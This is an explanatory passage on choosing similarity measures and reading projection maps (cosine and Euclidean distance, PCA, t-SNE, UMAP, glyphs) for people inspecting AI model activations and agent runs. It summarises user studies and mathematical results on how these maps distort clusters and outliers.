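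P and R are close together by Euclidean distance, and Q is the outlier because it is a much longer run. P and Q are nearly identical by cosine similarity, and R is the outlier because it deleted almost as many files as it edited. A reviewer looking for agents that delete an unusual share of the files they touch needs the cosine map. That map wouldn't show her the amount of damage, because a run with 10 edits and 1 deletion has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 to a run with 1,000 edits and 100 deletions.

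The disagreement disappears if every arrow has length 1. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, gives the identity behind this:

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), when ‖x‖ = ‖y‖ = 1

When vectors are scaled to length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order, because a smaller distance means a larger cosine. Q becomes (0.995, 0.0995) and lies only 0.10 from P, while R's distance from P stays at 0.63. If the software scaled the vectors first, a map captioned "Euclidean distance" therefore uses the same neighbour ranking as cosine similarity.

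Both measures also depend on the units of each column, which can be arbitrary when a model has learned the numbers. For example, a recommender might predict how much someone will like a film by multiplying each of the person's numbers by the film's matching number and adding up the results. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we triple the first number of every film and divide the first number of every person by three, every prediction stays the same. But the two films' vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8, so the films look similar.

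Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus pointed out this problem in 2024. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes the problem to training rather than to the measure. If training forces the vectors to have length 1, as it does in CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, stretching a column would break that rule. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. Euclidean distance has the same problem, since stretching a column changes it too. Bouhsine counts the layers inside deep networks among the doubtful cases, and many oversight maps would use activation vectors from those layers. The argument is algebraic and gives no estimate of how often real maps go wrong, but it's a good reason to find out which measure, if any, a model's training used.

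### What is lost by ignoring length

Kulkarni warns that a weak and a strong response to a medical treatment can have the same pattern but mean very different things to the patient. The same applies to activations. The message "The payment went through" had the activations (8, 6, 1, 0). A message with the activations (4, 3, 0.5, 0) would have a cosine similarity of 1 to it, although every unit responds half as strongly. Ignoring strength is convenient for sorting messages by topic, but it hides where a feature is unusually strong.

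Feng and Watanabe tested what information vector length can provide in text search, where a model turns a query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by similarity. They trained the same search model, Contriever, with several similarity measures. On a set of questions that require reasoning, the version trained with cosine, which ignores length, scored 7.4 out of 100 for the quality of its first ten results. A version that kept the length of the document vectors scored 12.7. When they ignored length in ranking documents with a model trained to use it, its score fell from 33.4 to 27.3, so length evidently contained information about relevance. In a model built on a small language model, however, length never came to indicate relevance, and using it made the results worse.

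Feng and Watanabe propose keeping length when the two items play different roles, as a query and a document do, and using cosine when the items are interchangeable, as when comparing two sentences for meaning. The rule held in all six kinds of task they examined. The items on a map are interchangeable, so cosine would fit the rule. However, they judged measures by how well a system performed its task, and an overseer may want to see strength even where it doesn't help the system. One compromise is to position the dots by cosine and show length by dot size.

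### Whether people agree with the computed similarity

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on AI models' internals. SemanticLens is a tool for searching and mapping the neurons (single units) of image-recognition networks. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate the neuron most, passes them through a second network such as CLIP, and averages the resulting vectors. It counts two neurons as similar if their averages have a high cosine similarity.

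To check this against human judgement, Dreyer and colleagues ran an odd-one-out experiment. For each question they picked two neurons at random. They made one set of ten patches by taking every second one of the first neuron's 20 most activating patches, and two more sets by splitting the second neuron's top 20. Participants saw the three sets in shuffled order and had to find the one that came from a different neuron. They also rated their confidence and the outlier's similarity to the other images, both from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. The experiment had six versions with 50 questions each, four using neurons from ResNet50v2 and two using neurons from related networks.

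The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They received $2 for about 15 minutes' work if they got more than 41 per cent right; guessing would give 33 per cent. They earned a bonus of $1 for scoring above 75 per cent and $1.50 for scoring above 85 per cent.

The workers found the outlier 85.6 per cent of the time. A computation that picked the two sets with the most similar vectors and labelled the third as the outlier was right over 97 per cent of the time. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the computation can be more reliable than people, though they add that these workers tend to rush.

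The human figure is probably too high for people in general, because it covers only 59 of 108 completed experiments. Dreyer and colleagues dropped everyone who scored below 55 per cent, and everyone whose confidence did not fall, as expected, when the sets looked more alike. The first rule selects people by the same score the study reports. If the 49 excluded participants had only been guessing, the average for all 108 would have been about 62 per cent. The questions were also fairly easy, since two random neurons usually respond to very different things, whereas people reading a map mostly need to distinguish close neighbours.

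Across this experiment and two companion studies, with more than 218 participants in total, the computed measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. In the odd-one-out experiment, computed similarity was strongly related to people's perceived similarity, confidence and accuracy. But people's own ratings of confidence and similarity were better than the computed score at identifying the questions that many people got wrong. People therefore tended to be less confident on harder questions, which is encouraging for oversight but doesn't measure calibration.

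Cosine and Euclidean distance did not differ significantly in how well they matched the similarity people perceived. Averaging each set's vectors before comparing them mattered more, and gave higher correlations than comparing the patches one by one. The choice of measure can still matter in other cases, because the two can disagree about neighbours when vectors differ in length, though only then. Averages of ten patches from the same second network may well have similar lengths, but raw activations can differ in length a great deal.

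A high score in this experiment also doesn't mean two neighbouring neurons do the same job. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and fish stripes, which are similar in meaning but may serve very different purposes in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

### Predicting which charts look alike

An overseer comparing a screenful of small charts will group them by eye, and a designer would like to know in advance which ones will look the same. Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI?*, tested whether networks trained on photographs can predict this. Their measure feeds two pictures x and y through the network and compares the activations at each position in several layers:

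d(x, y) = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖x̂ − ŷ‖²

The hats mean that the activations at each position have been scaled to length 1. A picture's distance from itself is 0, and the distance between two pictures grows as their activations diverge.

The first test used 247 scatterplots that 18 people with scientific backgrounds had sorted into groups for an earlier study. Long and colleagues grouped the same plots by computed distance and compared the results with the people's groups on four measures of agreement. On three of them, the best networks beat an older image measure called MS-SSIM, by 14.04 per cent on average, even though earlier researchers had tuned MS-SSIM on these scatterplots. When random numbers replaced what the networks had learned, the results dropped to about the level of a simple pixel-by-pixel comparison, which shows that the gain came from training on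 photographs.

The second test, which used 600 people's judgements of single colours, shapes and sizes, had mixed results. Most networks ranked differences in size almost exactly as people did when arranging all the circles on a page. Agreement on colour was fair, but networks with random numbers did nearly as well. Agreement on shape was weak, with rank correlations between −0.25 and 0.5. People may judge + and × to be similar because one is the other rotated, but the best network for shapes gave them very different activations.

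So these measures can help sort out scatterplots that look too much alike, but they can't replace user testing when the display consists of small symbols. Separate experiments have directly tested how well people judge similarity between star glyphs.

The second test also showed that people judge similarity differently depending on the task. When people arranged 16 circles of different sizes and colours on a page, they grouped them by colour first and then by size within each colour. When they saw three circles at a time and chose which of two was more like the third, they did not follow this order, and the groups were more local. Long and colleagues suspect that seeing everything at once makes people look for an overall order. Researchers collecting judgements for a map should probably use the arrangement task as well, because a map's readers also see all the items at once.

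### Fitting the measure to human judgement

If a network's similarities differ from people's, one can adjust them. The classic demonstration is now almost a decade old and used image networks that are long out of date. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected six sets of 120 photographs, for example of animals, fruits or furniture. More than 1,200 people rated pairs of pictures from 0 to 10 for similarity, and every pair within a set received ten ratings. Peterson and colleagues then modelled the similarity of pictures i and j as

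sᵢⱼ = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

where fᵢₖ is the activation of unit k for picture i and wₖ is a weight. With every weight at 1, this is the network's unadjusted similarity. Fitting means choosing weights that bring the sums close to the human ratings, so units that help to predict the ratings count for more and the rest count for less.

The table shows how much of the variation in human ratings the best network explained. In the strictest test, none of the pictures had been used for fitting.

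| Pictures | Before fitting | After fitting | After fitting, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Fitting helped in every set, but the strictest test removed much of the apparent gain for furniture and fruits. Weights fitted to a single set also transferred badly to others. Those fitted to animals explained only 2 per cent of the variation for furniture, compared with 19 per cent without any fitting. Weights fitted to five sets explained between 53 and 63 per cent of the variation in the sixth.

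In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues tested whether people found the fitted groupings easier to use. They had software sort new pictures into two, three or four groups, using either the unadjusted or the fitted similarities. They did the same with an older kind of image description that doesn't use deep networks. This gave 72 conditions with 40 people in each, or 2,880 in total. Participants saw one picture at a time, pressed a key to say which group it belonged to and learned whether they were right.

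With the deep network, people assigned pictures more accurately when the groups came from the fitted similarities (F = 66.28, p < 0.0001; chance is a very unlikely explanation, but these figures don't give the size of the gain). With the older image descriptions, people did much worse overall, and fitting made the groups harder to learn. A measure fitted to one collection of human ratings can evidently fail on new pictures, so its builders need to check it on items not used in the fitting.

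Later models match people's judgements much more closely. In one test in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), fitted image models picked the same odd one out as people did in 65.7 to 68.6 per cent of cases, while people agreed with one another in 61.92 per cent. But no fixed formula can match human similarity judgements in every case. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites psychological work going back to Tversky in 1977 that found that these judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. Someone may find item A more like B than B is like A, whereas Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same number in both directions.

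### A readable map or a revealing one

A similarity measure fitted to people's judgements makes a map easier to read because it puts things where people expect them. This is a drawback when the overseer is trying to find where the model differs from what people expect.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, measured how far people and networks can differ in what they treat as similar. They took 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements that people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects, and computed 20 million such choices from the activations of VGG-16, an image network from 2014. From each set they derived about 70 properties that explain the choices, and two experts rated what each property was about. Properties of meaning, such as being food, clearly dominated the human choices. The network's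 properties were more often visual, such as being round, green or stringy, or a mixture of both, and overall they were harder to interpret. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. Someone who expects a map of such a network to group foods together may therefore mistake a cluster of round things for an error, when it reflects what the network treats as similar.

Fitting distances to people's similarity ratings can hide what a network reacts to. In an invented example, each of three photographs has two activations, one for "dog" and one for "watermark". A clean picture of a terrier is (3, 0), a terrier with a watermark is (3, 4), and a safe with a watermark is (0, 4). By Euclidean distance, the watermarked terrier is 3 from the safe and 4 from the other terrier, so the safe is its nearest neighbour. People rating similarity would mostly ignore the watermark. If fitting to their ratings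 shrinks the second number to a quarter, the distance to the other terrier falls to 1 and the distance to the safe stays at 3. The two terriers are now neighbours, which looks sensible, but the reader no longer has any reason to suspect that the network reacts to watermarks.

Real networks have faults of this kind. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in ResNet50v2 that responds to watermarks and is highly relevant when the network recognises Lakeland terriers and safes. The same network relied on palm trees, carts and Indian people to recognise oxen, because they often appear with oxen in its training pictures. When Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of all three without an ox, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. Sorting pictures by what they depict would not have revealed these connections.

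Fitting is best justified when people already know what they are looking for. Searching a large collection, sorting runs by topic and giving newcomers an overview all go faster if similar things are where people expect them, and the learning experiment supports this. An unfitted map can also waste people's time, because a strange cluster may come from arbitrary units or a poor choice of layer rather than from anything the model does. But the measure should come from the model for audits, for finding unexpected faults and for checking whether a repair has changed the model, because these tasks depend on seeing what people would not have predicted. A strange cluster is then a reason to test the model on new inputs, as Dreyer and colleagues did with oxen, before calling it a fault.

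SemanticLens compares neurons by how a second network represents the pictures that activate them, so its similarities show neither what people think is similar nor how the first network uses those neurons. None of these experiments gave overseers a map of each kind and counted the faults they found, so the recommendation is based on what each measure keeps or discards. Where there is room for both, I would use the fitted measure to draw a map for navigation and list each item's nearest neighbours in the model beside the map.

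### Choosing and checking a measure

1. Write down what should count as alike before opening any software. "Two runs are alike if they delete a similar share of the files they touch" points to cosine, and "if they delete a similar number of files" points to Euclidean distance on the deletion count. Check the units of each column, whether an earlier step scales the vectors to length 1, and which measure the model's training used.

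2. Test the measure on pairs with a known answer. Ask people who know the material to list some pairs that should be close and some that should be far apart, without seeing the computed values. Include two items that differ only in strength and two that differ only in a fault that matters. If the measure puts the faulty item right next to the sound one, a map that uses it will hide that fault. Compare the results with a crude alternative, as Long and colleagues did with pixels and random networks, to see whether the measure adds anything.

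3. Compute each item's ten nearest neighbours under two measures and count how many appear on both lists. If most items share eight or nine, the choice hardly matters for this collection. Items that share only two or three deserve a look, because their place on the map depends on the formula. Do this with the original vectors, not with positions on the map, since the projection adds distortions of its own.

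4. Label the map with the measure and what it leaves out. A caption such as "Nearby runs have a similar mix of actions (cosine similarity); the number of actions does not affect position" tells readers what they can conclude from two neighbouring dots.

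## Reading distances and clusters on a similarity-arranged map

After choosing a similarity measure, a designer turns the similarities into positions on a page, from which readers draw conclusions about the model. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) present a tool that maps how each layer of an image network responds to a set of pictures. They read overlapping clusters for different kinds of shark as a sign that the layer confuses them, and several separate clusters of dogs as a sign that the network's responses to dogs vary a lot.

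Such a reading is right only if the overlap exists in the activations as well as on the map. It also depends on people noticing what the map shows and interpreting it as the designer intended. Researchers have studied the maps much more than their readers. The main experiments with people used dots that stood for documents or simulated data. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues evaluated their tool with expert users, but the other examples from AI models come from work that tested only algorithms.

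### Why a flat map has to distort

A flat map cannot show four items all at the same distance from one another. Three dots that are each 1 apart form an equilateral triangle, and the only point equally far from all three is the triangle's centre, which is 0.58 from each. The best compromise for four items is a square, with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41. No arrangement has a smaller ratio between its longest and shortest distances, because any four dots on a page include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least 1.41 times as long as the shorter of the other two.

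Someone who takes the square at face value will conclude that each item has two close neighbours and one that is farther away. The data contain no such pattern, and the pairs on the diagonals are arbitrary.

The problem is worse in large collections, because long lists of numbers tend to lie at similar distances from one another. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into 768 numbers. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to keep every distance, produced a fuzzy cloud with no useful structure, because a flat page can't hold so many nearly equal distances. Other methods distort some distances to keep others, so a reader needs to know which distances a map keeps.

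### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place the dots

Principal component analysis (PCA) works like a shadow cast straight onto a wall. The software subtracts the average from every column and looks for the direction w₁ along which the items spread out most:

w₁ = argmax over ‖w‖ = 1 of Var(w · x)

It then finds w₂, the direction of greatest spread at right angles to w₁, and plots each item x at (w₁ · (x − x̄), w₂ · (x − x̄)), where x̄ is the average item.

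A PCA projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two dots that are far apart on the map are at least that far apart in the data, provided the software hasn't rescaled the axes. Dots that touch may still be far apart in a direction the map doesn't show. The share of the total variance that the two axes capture indicates how much is missing. De Bodt and colleagues report 49 per cent for a set of mouse brain cells but only 6.6 per cent for the Wikipedia paragraphs.

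t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) aims to keep neighbours rather than distances. First, it turns the distances from each item i into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ over k ≠ i of exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Near items get a high probability and distant ones almost none. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the software finds the width σᵢ that gives item i about that many. An item far from everything gets a large σᵢ, so it ends up with as many neighbours as any other. The software then averages the two directions, so that for n items

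pᵢⱼ = (p(i|j) + p(j|i)) / 2n

Next, it calculates corresponding values for the dots y on the page:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ over all pairs k ≠ l of (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Finally, it moves the dots to make the divergence between the two sets of values as small as possible:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Two neighbours in the data (large p) whose dots lie far apart on the page (small q) add a lot to this sum. A pair with p near zero adds almost nothing wherever its dots lie, so the formula only weakly constrains the distance between separate clusters. Items that are not neighbours still don't pile up on one another, because the q values add up to 1 and crowding those items together would leave less of that total for true neighbours.

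UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) first links each item to its nearest neighbours, often 15 of them, and gives each link a weight. It then lays out this network as though the links were springs. Linked dots attract each other, and dots in general repel each other. De Bodt and colleagues explain that t-SNE can be understood in the same way, and that the main difference is UMAP's stronger attraction, which produces tighter clusters. Part of the white space on a UMAP map therefore comes from the method.

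Both t-SNE and UMAP improve the layout step by step from a starting position and can stop at different solutions, so two runs on the same data may give different maps.

On four data sets, de Bodt and colleagues measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest on the map, and how well distances on the map correlated with distances in the original data. t-SNE preserved neighbours best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling preserved distances best. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated large topics more clearly, and t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries.

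| Method | What it tends to preserve | What a reader should not assume |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The widest spread in the data | That dots close together are alike |
| t-SNE | Each item's nearest neighbours | That distances between clusters mean anything, or that outliers stand out |
| UMAP | Nearest neighbours, often in larger groups | That a wide gap means a large difference |

### Whether people take nearness as similarity

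A map of this kind is useful only if people take nearness to mean similarity. Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues (2003), in *Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations*, tested this with 44 students. Each student saw ten displays of black dots and was told that every dot stood for a document, such as a book or a news story. Three dots were labelled A, 1 and 2, and the students rated whether document A was more similar to 1 or to 2. The analysis used a scale from 1 (A is much more similar to document 1) to 9 (A is much more similar to document 2), with 5 meaning no difference. The researchers didn't tell the students how to judge similarity, and there were no right answers, so the experiment measured interpretation rather than accuracy.

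In all four displays where the distances differed, students rated the nearer pair as more similar. Across the ten displays, the correlation between relative distance and rated similarity averaged 0.43, and it was positive for 37 of the 44 students. Students took an average of 12.2 seconds per display.

Direction and grouping also influenced the ratings. In one display, document 1 lay to the side of A and document 2 lay the same distance above or below it. The average rating was 4.4, a slight preference for the horizontal neighbour, which fits a known illusion that makes vertical distances look longer. In another display with equal distances, A and document 2 belonged to the same visible clump of dots, and the average was 6.7, which is 1.7 points from neutral towards document 2. When document 1 was much nearer to A than document 2 was, the average moved only 1.0 from neutral. The comparison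 is rough because it uses single displays, but it suggests that grouping can matter at least as much as distance.

Both effects cause problems for reading t-SNE and UMAP maps. These maps have no correct orientation, so rotating one by 90 degrees leaves it equally valid but may change which pairs look close. Both methods also draw tight clusters, so readers' tendency to see members of a cluster as alike adds to any exaggeration by the software. A dot at the edge of a cluster may seem more similar to dots on the far side of that cluster than to a dot just across the gap, even when the opposite is true in the data.

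Some readers may also need help to see that nearness means similarity. *The effect of instructions on distance and similarity judgements in information spatializations* (2008) examined several types of display and found the connection less obvious to viewers than designers commonly assume. A caption explaining it is easy to add but may not be enough, since the Model Literacy study found that people who could answer questions about how t-SNE works often failed to apply that knowledge to a picture.

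Some tools sort thumbnails into a grid, with similar pictures side by side, instead of scattering dots. Every picture is visible because none overlap, but the grid spaces all neighbours equally. Two adjacent thumbnails may be near-duplicates or come from opposite sides of a wide gap in the data, and an outlier is as close to its neighbours as any other picture is to its own. A sorted grid therefore makes sense for browsing, but not for judging how distinct two groups are. To test whether sorting helps, an experimenter could time people looking for the same pictures in sorted and shuffled grids, and should also count errors, since sorting puts the most easily confused pictures next to each other.

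### Which projection people read best

De Bodt and colleagues describe user studies of projections as relatively rare. One of the few they cite found that the most effective projection method depends on the task. In another, novices preferred maps with gradual transitions, while experts preferred gradual or clustered maps depending on the data. A third found that people tend to ignore what a method was designed to preserve and use it as a black box.

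People also prefer eye-catching maps, and how well a map separates the classes affects its appeal. Preference is therefore a poor basis for choosing a map, because stronger attraction between neighbours can make clusters look more separate without any change in the data. A team that tries several methods and keeps the most striking map may well choose the one that most exaggerates the separation between clusters.

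Lakshika's *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, reports a more direct test of how people read these maps. In each trial, participants saw a flat map next to a tour and had to say whether the two showed the same data. The study recruited 127 people through Prolific. A tour is an animation of linear projections that looks like the shadow of a slowly turning object. It served as the reference because it doesn't bend or stretch the data.

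Each item in the simulated data had four numbers. Every data set in the main trials had three clusters that differed in size and shape, for example a spiral, a cube and a cone. Two clusters were close together and the third was further away. Lakshika varied the separation by multiplying the distances between cluster centres by factors from 0.1 to 1.1. Each participant completed 20 trials in random order. In 15 trials both displays showed the same data, with three trials for each of five methods: t-SNE, UMAP, PHATE, PaCMAP and TriMAP. In four trials the displays showed different data sets, and the remaining trial was an attention check. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

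The analysis covered the 15 "same" trials, which gave 127 × 15 = 1,905 judgements. For each method m, the model was

log-odds of answering "same" = μₘ + βₘ × separation + γⱼ

where μₘ is the method's starting level, γⱼ allows for differences between participants, and the slope βₘ shows how the answers changed with separation. Lakshika measured separation in two ways. The first divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them, and the second uses the smallest distance between items in different clusters. The two measures have different scales, so the sizes of their slopes aren't comparable.

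| Method | Slope, spread between and within clusters (95% interval) | Slope, smallest distance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 1.15 (0.19 to 2.11) | 0.59 (0.20 to 0.98) |
| PaCMAP | 0.51 (−0.43 to 1.45) | 0.22 (−0.16 to 0.60) |
| TriMAP | 0.03 (−0.92 to 0.99) | 0.20 (−0.20 to 0.59) |
| PHATE | −0.92 (−1.97 to 0.13) | −0.35 (−0.76 to 0.06) |
| t-SNE | −2.61 (−3.83 to −1.40) | −0.78 (−1.20 to −0.35) |

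The first measure runs from 0 for the least separated data to 1 for the most separated. If half of the participants matched the map to the tour at the lowest separation, a slope of 1.15 would raise that share to about 76 per cent at the highest, and a slope of −2.61 would lower it to about 7 per cent. The results for UMAP and t-SNE were statistically significant on both measures, while those for the other three methods were not.

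One data set suggests why the two methods differ. When its clusters were far apart, UMAP drew three well-separated groups, as the tour did. t-SNE drew the clusters close together and split one of them, so the map seemed to show four. As the true separation grew, the tour showed the change but the t-SNE map didn't, so the two looked less and less alike. UMAP did worse on another data set, whose clusters were close together. There, 67 per cent of participants matched the t-SNE map and none matched the UMAP map, though only three to six people judged each version.

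The analysis is seriously limited because it includes only trials whose right answer was "same", so a participant who always gave that answer would have scored 100 per cent. The design also encouraged that answer, which was right in 15 of the 19 trials other than the attention check. A general habit of answering "same" cannot explain why the slopes for UMAP and t-SNE differ, because each participant judged both, but a habit that depends on how the map looks could. For example, people who answered "same" whenever both displays showed three separate clumps would accept UMAP's maps of well-separated data, but they might accept a UMAP map of a different three-cluster data set just as readily.

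Calculating d′ would settle this, but it requires a false-alarm rate for each method at each degree of separation. The four "different" trials can't provide these rates because they all used the same scale factor. Lakshika also asked participants how confident they were, but the chapter doesn't report the results.

The slopes are probably less certain than the intervals suggest, because the model allows for differences between participants but not between the 18 data structures. The software also ran with its default settings, and different settings might have given different results. Real activation vectors have hundreds of numbers rather than four, and often form more than three clusters. The experiment is good evidence that people can interpret the same data differently in a t-SNE map than in a tour, but it doesn't show that people read UMAP maps of an AI model correctly.

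### Errors that no reader could see

Recent mathematical work helps explain what went wrong with t-SNE and identifies other errors in maps, but none of it tested the maps on readers.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* shows that readers cannot infer with certainty how strong a cluster is in the data from how strong it looks on the map. The argument starts by adding the same constant C to every squared distance. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out, so all the probabilities and the map stay the same.

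Suppose that items in the same cluster are always 1 apart and items in different clusters are 2 apart. The silhouette score compares an item's average distance a from its own cluster with its average distance b from the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score here is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances from 1 and 2 to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √104 ≈ 10.20, and lowers the score to about 0.015. The clusters have almost disappeared from the data, but the set of possible t-SNE maps is exactly the same. The proof covers any data set and any reduction in the score.

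Earlier proofs established that t-SNE does show clusters that are round and well separated, so not every t-SNE cluster is suspect. Adding a constant to all the distances leaves the order of the neighbours unchanged, so a map can show correctly which items are closest but misrepresent how distinct the groups are. Ignoring a constant can be useful, since random noise in many dimensions adds a similar amount to every distance.

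Outliers are a bigger problem for oversight. The same work measures an outlier by the gap between it and the rest of the data, relative to the width of the rest. In a large collection, no t-SNE map can show a value above about 3.3, however extreme the item is, and in practice the maps seldom showed more than 0.2. One test used 5,050 financial records, including 50 fraudulent ones that differed clearly from the others. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones, whereas PCA kept most of them apart. This happens because the probabilities p(j|i) for each item in t-SNE add up to 1 however far away the other items are, so even the most isolated item is drawn towards some of them. A reviewer looking for one strange agent run among a thousand should not rely on a t-SNE map.

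Adding items can also hide clusters that exist. With 400 simulated items in two clusters and 2,000 dimensions, a single extra item at the average position hid the division, because it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. UMAP was less sensitive to one such item, but several could change its clusters considerably. With 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 deliberately placed items halved the t-SNE map's silhouette score. An accidental item is unlikely to do as much damage as one placed on purpose, but a map can depend heavily on what else is in the collection.

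Another error affects items that belong in two clusters. Liu and colleagues showed that a t-SNE map puts such an item in only one of them. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *When One Point Is Not Enough*, address this by drawing the item more than once. Their software takes the network of neighbours that UMAP builds, removes redundant links, and examines the small area around each item. If removing the item would split that area into separate parts, the item may connect otherwise unrelated groups. The software then draws a copy of the item in each part that is strongly enough connected to it.

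They tried this on an image classifier that reads house numbers. The classifier had classified a 1 as a 7, and the ordinary UMAP map placed the picture among the sevens. An analyst would probably have concluded that the network was confident in its wrong answer. The new map also put a copy among the ones, which shows that the network's activations for this picture resemble those for both digits. The number of items copied depends on the settings and generally falls as the number of neighbours rises. Copies reflect the similarity measure, not human judgement. On a map of handwritten digits, one 8 appeared among the ones as well as the eights because the calculation compared pixels.

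The arrangement of whole clusters can be wrong too. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, check it with angles. They take an item i in one class and two items j and k in another, and measure the angle at i between the lines to j and k. They do this in the original data and on the map, and average the squared difference over many such triples:

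CADI = average of (cos θ_data − cos θ_map)²

If the angle is 60 degrees in the data and 20 degrees on the map, the triple contributes (0.50 − 0.94)² = 0.19. A score of 0 means the map has kept all the angles.

Gunaratne and colleagues demonstrate CADI on five hollow spheres, one inside another. UMAP drew them as separate blobs, which hid the nesting completely, yet this map had the best silhouette score. The map with the best CADI score came from the team's own method, as expected, since they designed the method to minimise CADI. That map did keep more of the nesting than UMAP's. CADI needs class labels, so researchers can't use it to check clusters that nobody has identified yet.

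These errors matter because people act on such maps. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation and inappropriate use were common, particularly when authors interpreted the picture by eye. One well-known mistake is to treat the distance between two clusters on the map as a measure of how similar they are. The review examined published interpretations rather than testing readers, so it doesn't show how often someone looking at a new map would make the same mistake.

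### Checks before acting on a cluster, gap or outlier

De Bodt and colleagues advise using a map to suggest hypotheses, which people should then test by other means. Suppose a reviewer has a map of 1,000 agent runs and sees 30 of them in a tight group, far from the rest. Four checks are worth making before she treats them as a new kind of fault.

1. Look up the neighbours in the original data. For each of the 30 runs, list the ten nearest runs on the map and the ten nearest in the data, and count how many appear on both lists. Chance alone would give about 0.1. If four match, the map has kept some real structure, but six of the ten dots around that run are not among its closest neighbours. For a gap, calculate the silhouette score from the original distances. For outliers, rank all the runs by the distance to their tenth-nearest neighbour in the data and read the records at the top of the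 list, even if they look ordinary on the map.

2. Repeat the run with different starting positions, then with a different perplexity or number of neighbours, and then without a random tenth of the items. If the group falls apart, it probably depended on one layout, one setting or a few items. If it survives, it may still be misleading, because repeated runs share the method's distortions. Adding a constant to the squared distances, for example, would leave every t-SNE run unaffected.

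3. Draw a second map with a method that works differently. t-SNE and UMAP both start from nearest neighbours, so agreement between them is weak support. PCA is more independent. If the group is far from the rest on a PCA map with unscaled axes, it is at least that far away in the data. If PCA doesn't show the group, check how much variance the two axes capture, and plot the next few components before dismissing it.

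When an expected cluster is missing, the cause may be the links between neighbours or the drawing. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) proposes a score to tell these apart. An item's score is the total weight of its links to items with the same label, divided by the total weight of all its links. If a faulty run has links of 0.9 and 0.8 to other faulty runs and one of 0.3 to a sound run, its score is 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. Low scores mean that the links don't separate the faulty runs from the sound ones, so no drawing based on them will. High scores don't guarantee a single cluster, because the faulty runs might form several small groups. A second score therefore measures the share of same-label items that each item is linked to. If both scores are high and the cluster still isn't visible, the problem is in the drawing.

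4. Show the distortion on the map. Colour each dot by the share of its ten nearest neighbours that the map has kept, and draw copies of items that belong to several groups. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, remove the numbers along the axes, which suggest that distances are measurable, and use the same scale in both directions. If a dot's colour shows that it has kept only one of its ten neighbours, the reviewer should open that run's record before concluding anything from its position.

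## Comparing many items drawn as glyphs

A dot on a map shows where the projection placed an item, but not the measurements behind that position. Replacing each dot with a glyph lets readers see several of those measurements without opening a record. This helps only if people can compare dozens of small symbols without confusing them. Experiments have measured how well people see differences between glyphs, using patient records, government statistics and invented numbers. They did not test how well people judge AI models.

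### How the common glyphs encode values

A star glyph has one spoke per measurement, with the spokes spaced evenly around a centre. The length of each spoke shows the value, and a line joins the ends of the spokes into a closed outline. A whisker glyph has the same spokes without the outline. A line glyph is a tiny line chart, with the measurements side by side and the height of the line showing each value.

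A flower glyph replaces each spoke with a petal. In *Out of the Plane*, van Onzenoodt, Vázquez and Ropinski used petals that grow wider as well as longer, so doubling a value roughly quadruples the petal's area. This makes high values stand out, but anyone who judges by area will overestimate them.

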